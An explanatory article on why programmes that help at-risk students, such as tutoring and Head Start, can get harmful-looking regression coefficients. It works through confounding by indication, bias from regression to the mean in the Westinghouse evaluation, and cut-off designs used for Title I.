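# Why Help for At-Risk Students Can Look Harmful: Predictive Coefficients, Confounding by Indication and the Separation of Targeting from Effect

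## How a helpful intervention gets a harmful-looking coefficient

Schools give tutoring, advising, special education and other help mostly to students who are expected to do badly. Many of those students do badly anyway, though fewer than would have without the help. In school records, getting help is therefore correlated with failing or dropping out. A statistical model fitted to those records may give tutoring a coefficient (the number by which the model weights a predictor) that looks like evidence of harm. That coefficient can be calculated correctly and be useful for prediction even where tutoring keeps students in school.

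Medicine has the same problem, since the sickest patients tend to get the most treatment. Epidemiologists call it confounding by indication. Here, an intervention is any action meant to improve a student's outcome, and targeting is the formal or informal process for deciding who gets it. That decision may rest on a teacher's hunch, a rule about grades, or a risk score, which is a numerical estimate of a student's chance of a bad outcome, based on school records.

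### A school of 1,000 students

A hypothetical school has 1,000 students. Two hundred are at high risk of dropping out, and 50% of them would drop out without tutoring and 40% with it. The other 800 are at low risk, and 5% of them would drop out without tutoring and 4% with it. Tutoring therefore helps both groups. The school has 200 tutoring places, and staff who know their students give 160 to high-risk students and 40 to low-risk ones.

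| | Tutored | Of whom drop out | Not tutored | Of whom drop out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 160 | 64 (40%) | 40 | 20 (50%) |
| Low-risk | 40 | 1.6 (4%) | 760 | 38 (5%) |
| All | 200 | 65.6 (32.8%) | 800 | 58 (7.25%) |

Fractional student counts are averages over many such schools. Of the tutored students, 32.8% drop out, compared with 7.25% of the others. This difference of 25.55 percentage points is the naive comparison, which subtracts the untutored group's outcomes from the tutored group's without accounting for targeting. Someone who saw only the bottom row might well conclude that tutoring more than quadruples the dropout rate.

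Without tutoring, 80 of the 160 high-risk students among the same 200 would drop out, as would two of the 40 low-risk ones, for a total of 82, or 41%. Tutoring lowered the rate by 8.2 points, to 32.8%, and kept about 16 students in school. Nobody can identify those 16 from the records, because a tutored student who would otherwise have dropped out looks the same there as one who would have stayed anyway.

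A small amount of targeting is enough to produce the reversal. If the school chose its 200 students at random, about 40 places would go to high-risk students. Tutored students would then drop out at a rate of 11.2% and the rest at 14%, so the naive comparison would favour tutoring by 2.8 points, which is its average benefit across the whole school. If high-risk students instead held 52 of the 200 places, both rates would be a little over 13%, and any further tilt towards high-risk students would make tutoring look harmful. Gelman and Hill describe this break-even point in *Causal inference using regression on the treatment variable*, using an imaginary treatment that improves every patient's health but goes only to the sicker patients, so that the treated and untreated groups end up with the same average health.

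At the other extreme, suppose the staff make no mistakes and give every place to a high-risk student. Tutoring then does the most good it can, keeping 20 students in school, but it also looks most harmful, because 40% of tutored students drop out compared with 5% of everyone else. A naive comparison makes tutoring look worse as a school gets better at identifying high-risk students.

### The effect and the prior difference

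The calculation with the 82 students depended on knowing what would have happened to the tutored students without tutoring, which no school knows. The usual definition of an effect includes this unknown. Each student has two possible outcomes, one with the intervention and one without, which statisticians call "potential outcomes". The effect for that student is the difference between them. Rubin (1974) gave an early and much-cited statement of this idea in an education journal, in *Estimating Causal Effects of Treatments in Randomized and Nonrandomized Studies*. He recommended random assignment wherever possible, but held that using carefully controlled data from non-random assignment was often reasonable and necessary.

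At most one of the two outcomes happens. Gelman and Hill illustrate this "fundamental problem of causal inference" with a table of hypothetical people. Every row has a question mark in place of one outcome, and therefore another in the effect column. Researchers compare groups instead, but the result also reflects any other differences between those groups.

The economists Angrist and Pischke, in *The Experimental Ideal*, show exactly what comes in. Start from the naive comparison, 32.8 minus 7.25. Subtract and add back the 41% of tutored students who would have dropped out without tutoring:

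32.8 − 7.25 = (32.8 − 41) + (41 − 7.25)

25.55 = −8.2 + 33.75

In general terms, with Y(1) for a student's outcome with the intervention and Y(0) for the outcome without it:

naive comparison = average of [Y(1) − Y(0)] among the helped + [average Y(0) among the helped − average Y(0) among the others]

The first term on the right is the average effect on those who got help. The second is the prior difference in underlying risk. Underlying risk is a student's chance of doing badly without the intervention, including risk from factors that no record shows. Angrist and Pischke call this second term selection bias. It reflects whom the school chose to help, and it would be there even if tutoring did nothing. In the invented school, it is about four times the size of the effect and has the opposite sign.

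The equation is an identity, so it holds for any data, whatever the reason the groups differ. But it cannot be used to find the 41%. An analyst with real records sees the 25.55 and has to find a way to learn how it divides.

Angrist and Pischke apply it to a question with a less contested answer, whether hospitals make people healthier. In a 2005 American survey, people rated their health on a scale from 1 (excellent) to 5 (poor). The 7,774 who had spent a night in hospital during the past year averaged 2.79, while the other 90,049 averaged 2.07. Few readers will take this as a reason to avoid hospitals, because they know that people go there when they are ill. It is easier to forget that students get tutoring when they are struggling, particularly when the comparison is one line in a long table of coefficients.

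### Three arrows

Confounding, in the sense used here, is a distortion of the naive comparison by something that influences both who gets the intervention and how they fare. *Confounding in health research* (2001) lists at least four distinct concepts that have gone by that name. A diagram with three arrows can show how risk, tutoring and dropout are related. One arrow goes from risk to tutoring, because staff choose students they are worried about. Another goes from risk to dropout, because those students are more likely to leave whatever the school does. The third goes from tutoring to dropout and represents the effect of tutoring.

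Two routes now connect tutoring with dropout. One is the direct arrow, and the other goes backwards from tutoring to risk and then forwards to dropout. The second is a backdoor path, the term Hernán and Robins (2024) use in *Causal Inference* for a route that begins with an arrow pointing into the treatment. It carries an association that the treatment did not cause. If tutoring had no effect on anyone, the direct arrow would disappear but the backdoor path would remain. In the invented school, the tutored students would then drop out at a rate of 41%, and the others still at 7.25%.

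Comparing students at the same level of risk closes the confounding path. Among high-risk students the rates are 40% with tutoring and 50% without, and among low-risk students they are 4% and 5%, so tutoring no longer looks harmful. This works so well only because the example has two levels of risk and we know every student's level. In real schools, staff also act on information that is never recorded. Soland (2014), in *Is "Moneyball" the next big thing in education?*, points out that teachers see attitudes and aspirations that statistical models usually leave out. To the extent that teachers choose students on that basis, part of the path stays open.

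Tutored students in the invented school really are more likely to drop out than untutored ones. Someone who has to guess which students will leave, and knows nothing else about them, should use that fact. Calling the association between tutoring and dropout an illusion would therefore be a mistake. The statistician Udny Yule used that word for such associations in 1903, and Hernán and Robins object to it.

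### What a regression coefficient measures

A regression expresses an outcome as a sum of predictors, each multiplied by a coefficient. With dropout as the outcome and tutoring (yes or no) as the only predictor, the coefficient is the difference between the two groups' averages, +25.55 points. If the analyst records graduation instead of dropout, the coefficient becomes −25.55. This is the "negative coefficient" that worries people about programmes meant to help. Gelman and Hill distinguish predictive comparisons, which are between different units (here, students), from causal ones, which are between different treatments of the same unit.

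Add risk to the regression as a second predictor and the coefficient on tutoring goes from +25.55 to about −5.1 points. The textbook formula for omitted variables accounts for the change:

coefficient without risk = coefficient with risk + (coefficient on risk × difference in the share of high-risk students)

High-risk students make up 80% of the tutored and 5% of the untutored, a difference of 0.75. The coefficient on risk is 0.409, so the formula gives −0.051 + 0.409 × 0.75 = 0.256, which matches the original coefficient up to rounding. If tutored and untutored students have the same mix of risk, or if risk is unrelated to dropout, the product is zero and the two coefficients are equal.

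The adjusted figure of −5.1 has the right sign, but it matches neither the 8.2-point average benefit to the students who got tutoring nor the 2.8-point average benefit if every student in the school were tutored. The coefficient is a weighted average of the 10-point benefit to high-risk students and the 1-point benefit to the others. Ordinary regression weights each group by its size and by how evenly it is split between tutored and untutored students. This is a smaller problem than a wrong sign, but it is a reason for care in quoting an adjusted coefficient as "the" effect of a programme.

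None of this matters for pure prediction. Schooling and Jones (2018), in *Clarifying questions about "risk factors"*, argue that confounding is irrelevant to predictive models because it is a causal concept. A predictor helps to find people who need help, but whether changing it would benefit them is a separate question, and a wrong answer can be expensive. Their example is high-density lipoprotein cholesterol, which predicts heart disease. Researchers treated it as a target for decades and developed a class of drugs to raise it. The drugs failed, and later evidence suggested that it was a predictor but not a cause.

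Treatments are good predictors because they carry information about the prescriber's judgement. Sperrin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* that whether a patient already takes blood-pressure drugs can stand in for relevant facts that the model lacks. They also report that the predictive coefficient on these drugs commonly has the opposite sign from their causal effect. An analyst can force the coefficient to the value that trials support, but the model then usually predicts less accurately. More data on the same predictors will not resolve this conflict between accurate prediction and a correct causal effect.

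The conflict becomes dangerous when someone uses the model to make a decision. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) discusses a model of cardiovascular disease built from the records of more than 400,000 people in New Zealand. For a woman who smokes and takes medication to lower her blood pressure, the model predicts a five-year risk of 11%. If only the medication entry is changed to "no", the predicted risk falls to 8%. This would be a poor reason to stop her medication. The most likely explanation for the difference is a history of high blood pressure, which the model omits and which both led to the prescription and raised the risk.

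A head teacher could make the same mistake with the invented school's one-predictor model. Switching a tutored student's entry to "no" lowers the predicted risk from 32.8% to 7.25%, but cancelling tutoring for all 200 tutored students would raise their actual dropout rate to 41%. Fitting the model only to untutored students doesn't show what would happen to tutored students without tutoring either. That model also predicts 7.25%, because most untutored students were ones nobody thought needed a tutor. Van Geloven and colleagues make the same point about patients, noting that restricting the data by treatment is another way of conditioning on treatment.

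They also give three conditions for reading a coefficient causally: the other predictors must account for all the confounding, the way people entered the data must not itself have created an association, and no predictor may be a consequence of the treatment. People who build predictive models usually choose predictors to improve accuracy, without these conditions in mind. The last condition is easy to break in a school. Including spring grades will probably make a model better at predicting dropout. But if tutoring works by raising spring grades, comparing students with equal spring grades removes part of the benefit from tutoring's coefficient and may make the tutored students look weaker.

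*On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction* (2023) observes that schools often still decide which individual students to help using risk scores that predict academic outcomes without accounting for the available interventions. Such a score may be good at ranking students by their risk of poor outcomes without showing which of them tutoring would help.

### Three situations that people call reverse causation

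People often explain the harmful-looking coefficient by saying that failure causes tutoring, rather than the reverse. This explanation is partly right, but it covers three situations, and an analyst's options differ in each.

Sometimes the outcome is already under way when help begins. A student stops attending in October, a counsellor arranges tutoring in November, and the school takes the student off its rolls in March. The school's file then shows tutoring before the removal, even though the student had stopped attending before the tutoring was arranged. Drug researchers call this protopathic bias, which occurs when a doctor prescribes a drug for symptoms of an undiagnosed disease. *Reverse causation bias*, a simulation study, gives the example of a rare skin lymphoma that doctors can at first mistake for eczema. If they prescribe tacrolimus ointment before the lymphoma is diagnosed, the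 ointment appears to have caused the cancer.

Reverse causation in the strict sense means only that the outcome, or an early stage of it, influences the supposed cause. Dropping out cannot cause tutoring that took place the previous autumn, but early signs of dropout can. *Assessing causality in epidemiology* discusses tuberculosis and alcohol, where undiagnosed disease may push people to the margins of society and so into drinking. It suggests that investigators check whether the disease was present before the diagnosis they are studying. A school could similarly check attendance in the weeks before the first tutoring session.

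In other cases, a forecast prompts the help before anything has gone wrong. A ninth-grader attends every day but arrived with poor mathematics scores, so a teacher or a piece of software flags the student as at risk, and the school provides tutoring. The poor scores, or whatever lies behind them, lead to the forecast and so to the tutoring, and separately they make dropping out more likely. This is confounding, with risk as the shared cause. If a recorded risk score alone decided who got tutoring, an analyst who has that score knows everything that systematically governed the choice. The analyst can then compare students with similar scores, provided the school tutored some and not others. If a teacher made the forecast without recording it, the analyst has no such score to use.

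Finally, a third factor can increase both tutoring and dropout, even when nobody predicts which students will drop out. Suppose a government pays for tutoring in poor districts, and any student there may sign up. Poverty then leads to more tutoring and also raises the dropout rate. In a comparison across districts, some of poverty's effect on dropout will look like an effect of tutoring. Comparing students within the same district removes that part of the distortion, but adjusting for each student's earlier attendance would not be an adequate replacement for that comparison.

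Methodologists differ on whether to separate reverse causation from confounding. Hernán and Robins count it as confounding when an undetected illness stops people exercising and is later diagnosed, though this is often called reverse causation. Van Geloven and colleagues use a separate diagram for cases where the outcome affects the predictor. Much of the difference depends on how the outcome is defined. If dropout means the date recorded on a form, the student's earlier disengagement is a separate cause of both the tutoring and the dropout. If dropout means the whole process of leaving, the disengagement is part of the outcome, and that part caused the tutoring. Under either definition, disengagement affects who gets tutoring, so a naive comparison of tutored and untutored students misstates the effect of tutoring.

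### The same sign from real harm

Tutoring helps in the invented school because the example was built that way, so none of this shows that tutoring works. Without the separate rows for high and low risk, the two rates of 32.8% and 7.25% are consistent with tutoring that helps, does nothing or harms. If the tutored students' risk without tutoring was 41%, tutoring lowered it by 8.2 percentage points. If it was 32.8%, tutoring had no effect. If it was 30%, tutoring raised it by 2.8 points, perhaps by taking students out of lessons they needed. In all three cases the tutored students started at much higher risk than the rest, so evidence that staff targeted the right students cannot show which case is true. Without further assumptions, the effect on the tutored students could be anything from a 67.2-point reduction in risk to a 32.8-point increase.

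Even with hospitals, where the benign explanation seems obvious, Angrist and Pischke allow that a stay might do some patients net harm, since hospitals expose them to infectious people and dangerous machines. Similarly, the fact that students were at risk to begin with is a good reason to distrust a bad coefficient as evidence of harm, but it is not evidence that the intervention helped.

A treatment that helps on average can also harm some people. Hernán and Robins sort people into four types by their two possible outcomes: the doomed, who have the bad outcome either way; the immune, who avoid it either way; the helped, who have it only without treatment; and the hurt, who have it only with treatment. The fall in the high-risk students' dropout rate from 50% to 40% could mean that tutoring helps 10 in every hundred and hurts nobody, or that it helps 15 and hurts 5. A tutored student who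 drops out may be doomed or hurt, and the school cannot tell which from its records because only one of that student's two possible outcomes ever happens.

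## The Head Start dispute and the arithmetic of selection, 1960–1982

Comparing students at the same level of risk gave the right sign in the invented school because the analyst knew every student's level. Evaluators of real programmes usually have only a test score or some facts about the family, which measure risk with error. When a programme serves the neediest children, adjusting for these measures usually makes the programme look worse than it is. Psychologists and economists worked out why around 1970, during a dispute over the American preschool programme Head Start.

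### The Westinghouse study

Head Start, which prepares poor children aged three to five for school, began in 1965 as part of President Johnson's campaign against poverty. According to Barnow's *Evaluating Project Head Start* (1973), it was so popular that its first-year budget grew from $17 million to $103 million. By 1969 officials at the Office of Economic Opportunity, a federal antipoverty agency, wanted to know whether it worked. Their long-term studies would take years, so they paid the Westinghouse Learning Corporation and Ohio University for a one-year evaluation of children who had already been through the programme.

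Westinghouse Learning Corporation's *The impact of Head Start* (1969) compared former Head Start children with children from the same neighbourhoods who had been eligible but had not attended. The researchers drew 300 centres at random from a national list and screened 225 of them to find 104 that could take part. Of these, 75 ran only in summer and 29 ran all year. For each centre, they picked eight former Head Start children at random in each of the first three grades. They also looked for eight comparison children per grade, whom they matched to the Head Start children on age, sex, ethnic background and kindergarten attendance. All the children took a test of language-related abilities and a readiness or achievement test for their grade.

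Nobody had tested the children before the programme, so nobody knew whether the two groups had started at the same level. Instead, the researchers interviewed parents and scored each family on an index of social position, which combined the occupation and education of the head of the household. They adjusted for this index by analysis of covariance, which is mathematically the same as a regression that predicts the test score from the index, a yes-or-no variable for Head Start and any other predictors. Here a high score is good, so a negative coefficient on the Head Start variable makes the programme look harmful.

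Most of the analyses showed a zero or negative effect for summer programmes and a small positive one for full-year programmes. The researchers judged the effects too small to matter in practice and recommended phasing out the summer programmes as soon as possible and replacing them with full-year ones. Two decades later ASPE, the planning and evaluation office of the US health department, still summarised the summer result as no lasting impact, though by then Head Start was spending over $1.2 billion a year.

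The two groups differed in their family circumstances. Barnow tabulated figures for first-graders from the summer sample who lived with both parents. The Head Start families had an average income of $5,049 and 4.7 children, against $5,859 and 4.1 children for the comparison families. The Head Start children scored slightly lower on the ability test, averaging 19.13 against 19.30. This naive comparison cannot by itself show whether Head Start helped.

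### Regression to the mean

In 1970 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Albert Erlebacher published *How Regression Artifacts in Quasi-Experimental Evaluations Can Mistakenly Make Compensatory Education Look Harmful*. Compensatory education is extra schooling meant to make up for disadvantage. Such programmes go to the neediest children, and evaluators then look for a comparison group among the remaining children, who are on average more able. Campbell and Erlebacher argued that both matching and covariance adjustment then err towards making the programme look harmful, whether or not the evaluator has pretests.

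Their argument depends on regression to the mean, the tendency of people selected for an extreme score to score closer to their group's average the next time, even without any intervention. A test score reflects both ability and luck, such as a good night's sleep or a few lucky guesses. Children who score far above their group's average have usually had some good luck, which may not recur.

Suppose Head Start children average 4 points on a pretest and comparison children average 6, and that within each group half the variation in scores comes from ability and half from luck. An evaluator pairs a Head Start child with a comparison child, both of whom scored 5. The Head Start child scored one point above the Head Start average. On average, half of that point is luck, so the best estimate of the child's ability is 4.5. The comparison child scored one point below the comparison average, so by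 the same reasoning the best estimate of that child's ability is 5.5. On the next test, the comparison child will score one point higher on average, even if Head Start has no effect.

The same one-point difference appears in pairs where both scored 3 and in pairs where both scored 7. Neither a more exact match on the pretest nor a larger sample will remove it.

Victor Cicirelli, lead author of the Westinghouse study, replied in the same volume, as did John Evans and Jeffry Schiller. The three also defended the study together elsewhere that year. The economist Barnow (1972), in *Conditions for the Presence or Absence of a Bias in Treatment Effect*, responded to a point from each reply. Cicirelli argued that any artifact would be small because the two groups differed only a little in social and economic status. Barnow answered that this does not follow unless we know how status relates to ability,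 since it is easy to construct a case in which a small difference in status accompanies a large bias.

Evans and Schiller argued that regression artifacts should be minimal because the study had matched children on characteristics such as sex, race and kindergarten attendance. They were partly right, because researchers can record a child's sex with almost no error, and matching on it therefore causes little regression toward the mean. But matching on sex does not remove differences in ability between girls who went to Head Start and girls who did not. Barnow thought the study should also have matched on socioeconomic status.

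### A useless programme with a coefficient of −1

Barnow nevertheless thought that Campbell and Erlebacher had claimed too much, and built a series of small models to find out when they were right. In each one he assumed that children's ability did not grow between the tests and that the programme had no effect on anyone. Any nonzero coefficient would therefore be bias.

His version of their argument has two equations:

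X = X* + u

Y = X* + v

X* is a child's true ability, X is the pretest score, and Y is the score on a posttest taken after the programme. The letters u and v stand for luck on each test. Luck averages zero and is unrelated to ability or to luck on the other test. The pretest's reliability is the share of the variation in its scores that comes from ability. It ranges from 0, when scores vary only because of luck, to 1, when luck has no effect.

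For a child from a group with average ability m, and with reliability R within that group, the expected posttest score is:

(1 − R) × m + R × X

This is a compromise between the group's average and the child's own pretest. The less reliable the test, the more the group's average counts. With R = 0.5, the expected posttest is 2 + 0.5X for a Head Start child and 3 + 0.5X for a comparison child. If Z is 1 for Head Start children and 0 for the others, one equation covers both groups:

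expected Y = 3 + 0.5X − 1.00Z

The coefficient on Head Start is −1.00, although Head Start had no effect. The unadjusted difference would have been −2, so adjusting for the pretest removed only half of the prior difference. The other half remains in the programme's coefficient because group membership still predicts differences in ability that the pretest missed.

Barnow also simulated 2,000 children according to these rules. In the regression, the coefficient on Head Start was −0.9955, about fifteen times its standard error. An evaluator who looked only at statistical significance would have taken this as overwhelming evidence of harm. A large sample reduces chance error but not this bias.

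If the evaluator in this model subtracts each child's pretest score from the posttest score, the average gain is zero in both groups, which is the right answer. Campbell and Erlebacher knew this but were reluctant to recommend gain scores for any purpose, and Barnow agreed that gain scores mislead when the groups grow at different rates. Later researchers took the idea of comparing students with themselves much further in studies of homework help and special education.

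### How much of the gap remains

The two groups in that model came from separate populations. In a second model, Barnow drew all the children from one population and sent the half with the lower true ability to Head Start. Solving his equations gives a formula that fits both cases:

bias = D × (1 − P) / (1 − P × r²)

D is the average ability of the helped children minus that of the others. It is negative when the programme serves weaker children. P is the reliability of the pretest across both groups combined, and r² is the share of the variation in ability that group membership explains. This share would be 0 if the groups had the same average ability, and 1 if everyone within each group were equally able.

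The formula follows from asking how well the pretest measures ability inside each group, because a regression that includes group membership uses differences within groups to decide how much weight the pretest deserves. Set the variance of ability across all children to 1. A share r² of it lies between the groups, which leaves 1 − r² within them. Luck has a variance of (1 − P)/P, and this is the same within groups as overall, because luck had nothing to do with who was in which group. The reliability within groups is therefore:

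(1 − r²) / [(1 − r²) + (1 − P)/P] = P(1 − r²) / (1 − P × r²)

The pretest's coefficient in the regression is this within-group reliability. Since luck averages out in both groups, the gap in average pretest scores equals the gap in ability, D. The adjustment therefore removes the within-group reliability times D and leaves the rest. The share of D that remains is 1 minus the within-group reliability, which equals (1 − P)/(1 − P × r²), the fraction in the formula.

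In the model with averages of 4 and 6, the gap D is −2 and half of all the variation in ability lies between the groups, so r² is 1/2. Reliability is 0.5 within each group but 2/3 across all the children, because ability varies more in the whole sample than within a group, while luck varies by the same amount. The bias is then −2 × (1/3)/(2/3), which is −1.00 again.

In the model that splits one population by true ability, the pretest also has an overall reliability of 2/3. The lower half averages 2.26 points less ability than the upper half, and r² is 0.64. The bias is about −1.31, close to the −1.28 that Barnow found in a simulation of 2,000 children.

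If the programme has an effect, the coefficient is the sum of that effect and the bias. A version of Head Start that raised every child's score by one point would have a coefficient of about −0.31 in this model. The table shows how the bias changes with the quality of the pretest when the gap in ability is two points and group membership explains half the variation.

| Reliability of the pretest across all children | Share of the ability gap left after adjustment | Coefficient for a useless programme |
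|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0 |
| 0.9 | 18% | −0.36 |
| 0.8 | 33% | −0.67 |
| 0.67 | 50% | −1.00 |
| 0.5 | 67% | −1.33 |
| 0 | 100% | −2.00 |

Even a test with a reliability of 0.9 leaves almost a fifth of the gap in place. The bias disappears only if the pretest has no error or the groups start with the same average ability, as they do on average after random assignment.

The direction of the bias depends on which group started ahead. Campbell (1976) pointed out in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* that universities and other selective programmes take people who are already doing well, so incomplete adjustment makes these programmes look effective even if they are worthless. Compensatory programmes take people who are struggling, so the same mistake makes them look harmful when they have no effect. He suspected that most people find the error in favour of universities benign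 because it confirms what they already believe. He added that adjustment also falls short when a pretest consistently measures something irrelevant to the posttest, not only when luck affects the scores.

### Choosing on the score itself

Barnow then changed only the selection rule for the same simulated children. He sent the half with the lowest pretest scores, which partly reflected luck, to Head Start instead of the half with the lowest true ability. The coefficient on Head Start was now zero in theory and 0.02 in the simulation, well within chance error.

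This is surprising at first, because the groups are still very unequal and the pretest is as unreliable as before. The Head Start children average 1.84 points less true ability than the others, and a naive comparison of posttests would show that whole difference as harm. But now the pretest score determines which group a child is in, so knowing the group adds no information about the child's ability once the score is known.

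In the split by true ability, by contrast, the dividing line was an ability of 5. If a Head Start child and a comparison child both score 5 on the pretest, the Head Start child's true ability must be below 5 and the comparison child's above it. Group membership therefore predicts ability even among children with the same score, and the regression counts that difference in ability as an effect of Head Start.

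Goldberger (1972), in *Selection Bias in Evaluating Treatment Effects*, proved both results algebraically. When abilities and luck follow normal (bell-shaped) distributions, the expected posttest score is a straight-line function of the pretest score across the whole population. Selecting on the pretest cuts that line into two pieces, one for each group. Each group stays on its piece of the original line because selection doesn't change the distribution of posttest scores among children with the same pretest score. The coefficient on Head Start measures the vertical jump between the two pieces, which is zero in this case.

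The bias formula does not contradict this, because it applies only when luck on the pretest is unrelated to who gets the programme. When pretest scores decide who gets it, Head Start will by chance enrol some able children who scored below their ability, and the comparison group will include some weaker ones who scored above theirs.

Those lucky and unlucky children make gain scores misleading, although gain scores had worked well in the earlier models. In Barnow's model, the Head Start children's average rises from 3.62 on the pretest to 4.08 on the posttest without any help from the programme, while the other children's average falls by the same 0.46 points. Comparing the two groups' gains would therefore make a programme with no effect appear to have a benefit of 0.92 points.

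| Who goes to Head Start | Naive comparison of posttests | After adjusting for the pretest | Comparison of gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children from a less able population | −2.00 | −1.00 | 0 |
| The lower half on true ability | −2.26 | −1.31 | 0 |
| The lower half on the pretest | −1.84 | 0 | +0.92 |

The programme has no effect in any row. No calculation on the test scores is right in every case, so an evaluator has to know how the children were chosen before deciding which calculation to trust.

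Adjusting for the score that decided who was chosen gives an unbiased estimate even if that score is full of error, but adjusting for another score of the same quality does not. Suppose a school chooses children on a September test, but the evaluator has only the results of an equally reliable October test of the same ability. The October scores only approximate the September ones, and the luck in them played no part in the choice, so the bias formula applies again. With Barnow's numbers, a programme with no effect gets a coefficient of about −0.86.

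Goldberger also calculated how much precision an evaluator loses by selecting children on the pretest instead of at random. When the programme goes to everyone below the average score, the pretest and group membership are closely correlated, so their contributions are hard to separate by regression. Their squared correlation is 0.637, which multiplies the sampling variance of the coefficient by 1/(1 − 0.637), or about 2.75. A study would need 275 children selected on the pretest to match the precision of 100 assigned at random. This ratio does not depend on the reliability of the test or on how much the children vary in ability.

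Goldberger called the criticism of compensatory evaluations "seriously misleading" in light of the result for selection on the pretest. That seems too harsh. The result corrects Campbell and Erlebacher's general claim, because a less able treatment group is not enough to produce bias once the evaluator adjusts for the pretest, but it does not show that the Westinghouse study was free of bias. Goldberger acknowledged that neither of his two cases literally describes reality. Children cannot be selected on true ability because nobody can observe it, but the bias returns if parents and staff act on unrecorded knowledge of a child.

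### The unanswered question about Head Start

The Westinghouse researchers had no pretest, so Barnow asked whether family background could replace it. He built a model in which Head Start takes 90% of children from low-status families, 50% from middle-status families and 10% from high-status families, choosing at random within each band. Able children are much more likely to end up in the comparison group, but a regression that adjusts for family status still gives an unbiased estimate of the program's effect, even without a measure of ability. In a simulation of 2,100 children, the coefficient was 0.08, compatible with the true value of zero.

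So the Westinghouse adjustment could have been sound if family status had determined who attended and selection had otherwise been random. Barnow cited one observer, Lois Murphy, who maintained that selection within status groups was not random, but she was relying on personal experience that might not apply nationally. Campbell argued that even if local staff did choose by family status, they may have judged it differently from the researchers, who used an index, and the evaluation would again depend on a proxy.

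The bias could even have run the other way. Attendance was voluntary, and if the most ambitious poor parents were most likely to enrol their children, those children may have been better prepared than their families' status suggested. Barnow noted that data of this kind cannot refute Campbell and Erlebacher's model, because they provide no way to test whether the Head Start children came from a less able population. He thought the Westinghouse researchers' main failing was that they never stated their assumptions about selection.

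Barnow later reanalysed the Westinghouse data. He replaced the index of social position with separate variables for each parent's education and occupation, added family size, income and other characteristics, and used individual children where the original study had used neighbourhood averages. He also allowed the effect to differ between groups. This time Head Start appeared to benefit minority children and white children from families headed by their mothers, though he found no evidence that the benefits were permanent. Adding background variables should account for more of the prior difference, but it cannot show that none remains. Barnow wrote that nobody could ever establish whether the data could give an unbiased answer.

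Campbell was more certain, writing in 1976 that incomplete adjustment "almost certainly" accounted for the significantly harmful effects of the summer programme. He also blamed it for much of the poor record of compensatory education. His best evidence came from outside the Westinghouse data, in the very few studies that had assigned children to compensatory programmes at random. Their results were much more optimistic, as we would expect if he was right, but these studies may well have tested better programmes than the average summer Head Start centre.

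Campbell also listed faults in the tests that could make a programme look harmful. Some tests were too difficult for the children who took them. Raw scores and grade-equivalent scores can make the gap between two groups appear to widen during a period of rapid growth. Tests also tend to be more reliable at the end of a programme than at the beginning, and for the comparison group than for the children in the programme. These problems would remain even with a pretest.

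### From the cut-off design to Title I

Donald Thistlethwaite and Campbell had introduced a practical form of the result for selection on a known score a decade before Barnow and Goldberger wrote, in *Regression-Discontinuity Analysis* (1960). They studied an American scholarship competition in which students who scored above a certain level received a certificate of merit and public recognition, while those just below received only a letter of commendation. They wanted to know whether the recognition changed what students did next.

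In a cut-off design, an analyst plots the later outcome against the score that decided who got the intervention. If the intervention had no effect, the outcome should change smoothly as the score passes the cut-off. The analyst fits a line on each side of the cut-off, and the vertical gap between the lines at that point is the estimated effect. If a tutoring programme takes every student who scores below 40, the key comparison is between students who scored 39 and students who scored 41, who are likely to be much alike except that only the first group got tutoring.

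An earlier study of the same competition had compared certificate winners with non-winners matched on several background characteristics. It suggested that recognition helped students win other scholarships and made them more favourable towards intellectual life. The cut-off analysis supported the effect on scholarships but not the one on attitudes. Because the certificates went to stronger students, incomplete adjustment would tend to produce false benefits, so the failure to find the attitude effect again is consistent with Campbell's later account.

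An unusual advantage of this design for evaluating help to at-risk students is that the analyst need not know what the score measures, how reliable it is or how far the two groups differ in ability. But the score must have decided who got the help, and the fitted lines must have the right shape. If the true relation between score and outcome is curved, fitting straight lines can produce a false jump at the cut-off. Analysts now usually reduce this danger by relying on students close to the cut-off.

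School districts later used the design on a large scale under Title I, the part of a 1965 federal law that pays for extra teaching of low-achieving children in poor areas. The federal government offered districts a choice of evaluation designs, and William Trochim's *Methodologically Based Discrepancies in Compensatory Education Evaluations* (1982) compared the results. Evaluations that used the norm-referenced design typically showed that Title I helped, while those that used the cut-off design typically showed no effect or slight harm.

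The norm-referenced design has no local comparison group. It assumes that without the programme, pupils would have held the same rank in a national sample from pretest to posttest, and it counts any rise in rank as a benefit. It shares a weakness with the gain score. If a district chooses pupils because they did badly on the pretest, some of them had bad luck that day and will climb without help, as Barnow's Head Start children climbed from 3.62 to 4.08. Using a separate test to choose the pupils removes most of this problem, but some can remain if the two tests are close together and the same bad week affects both. The average will also rise if the pupils who make the least progress leave before the posttest, or if the national sample took its tests at a different time of year.

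All of these would tend to make the programme look better than it is, or at least could, so the positive results are hard to accept at face value. The cut-off results have weaknesses too. Teachers do not always follow a cut-off. If they admit pupils who scored above it but seemed to be struggling, and leave out pupils who scored below it but seemed to be coping, their private knowledge again determines who gets help, and the programme will look worse than it is. And when a test is so hard or so easy that many pupils bunch at the lowest or highest possible score, the line bends at that end, and a straight-line fit may show a false jump in either direction.

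Where districts kept to the cut-off, their estimates deserve more trust than the norm-referenced ones, because they do not require guessing how pupils would have ranked without help. But the norm-referenced figure averages the effect over everyone in the programme, while the cut-off figure describes the effect on pupils who only just qualified. A programme that helped the weakest readers a good deal and the borderline ones not at all could have produced both results without any bias.

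## Medicine names the problem: confounding by indication, from 1983

While psychologists and economists argued over compensatory education, epidemiologists were working out the same problem for drugs and operations. The word "confounding" may have reached them from social science. Vandenbroucke (2002), in *The history of confounding*, finds it in a 1959 paper by the survey statistician Leslie Kish and thinks Campbell's writings on research design may have carried it into epidemiology. *Control of confounding in the assessment of medical technology* (Greenland and Neutra, 1980) already used the phrase "confounding by indication", where an indication is a doctor's reason for giving a treatment. The best-known argument about it is in *The Need for Randomization in the Study of Intended Effects*, a short paper the epidemiologist Olli Miettinen published in 1983.

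### Intended and unintended effects

Miettinen distinguished a treatment's intended effects from its unintended ones. A doctor prescribes a blood-pressure drug to prevent a stroke. To decide who needs it, the doctor considers several blood-pressure readings, family history, headaches, stress, diet and how much the drug is likely to help. The prescription therefore reflects a forecast of the outcome the drug is meant to change. If that forecast is at all accurate, a naive comparison of treated and untreated patients makes the drug look less effective than it is, or even harmful, as it did with tutoring in the invented school.

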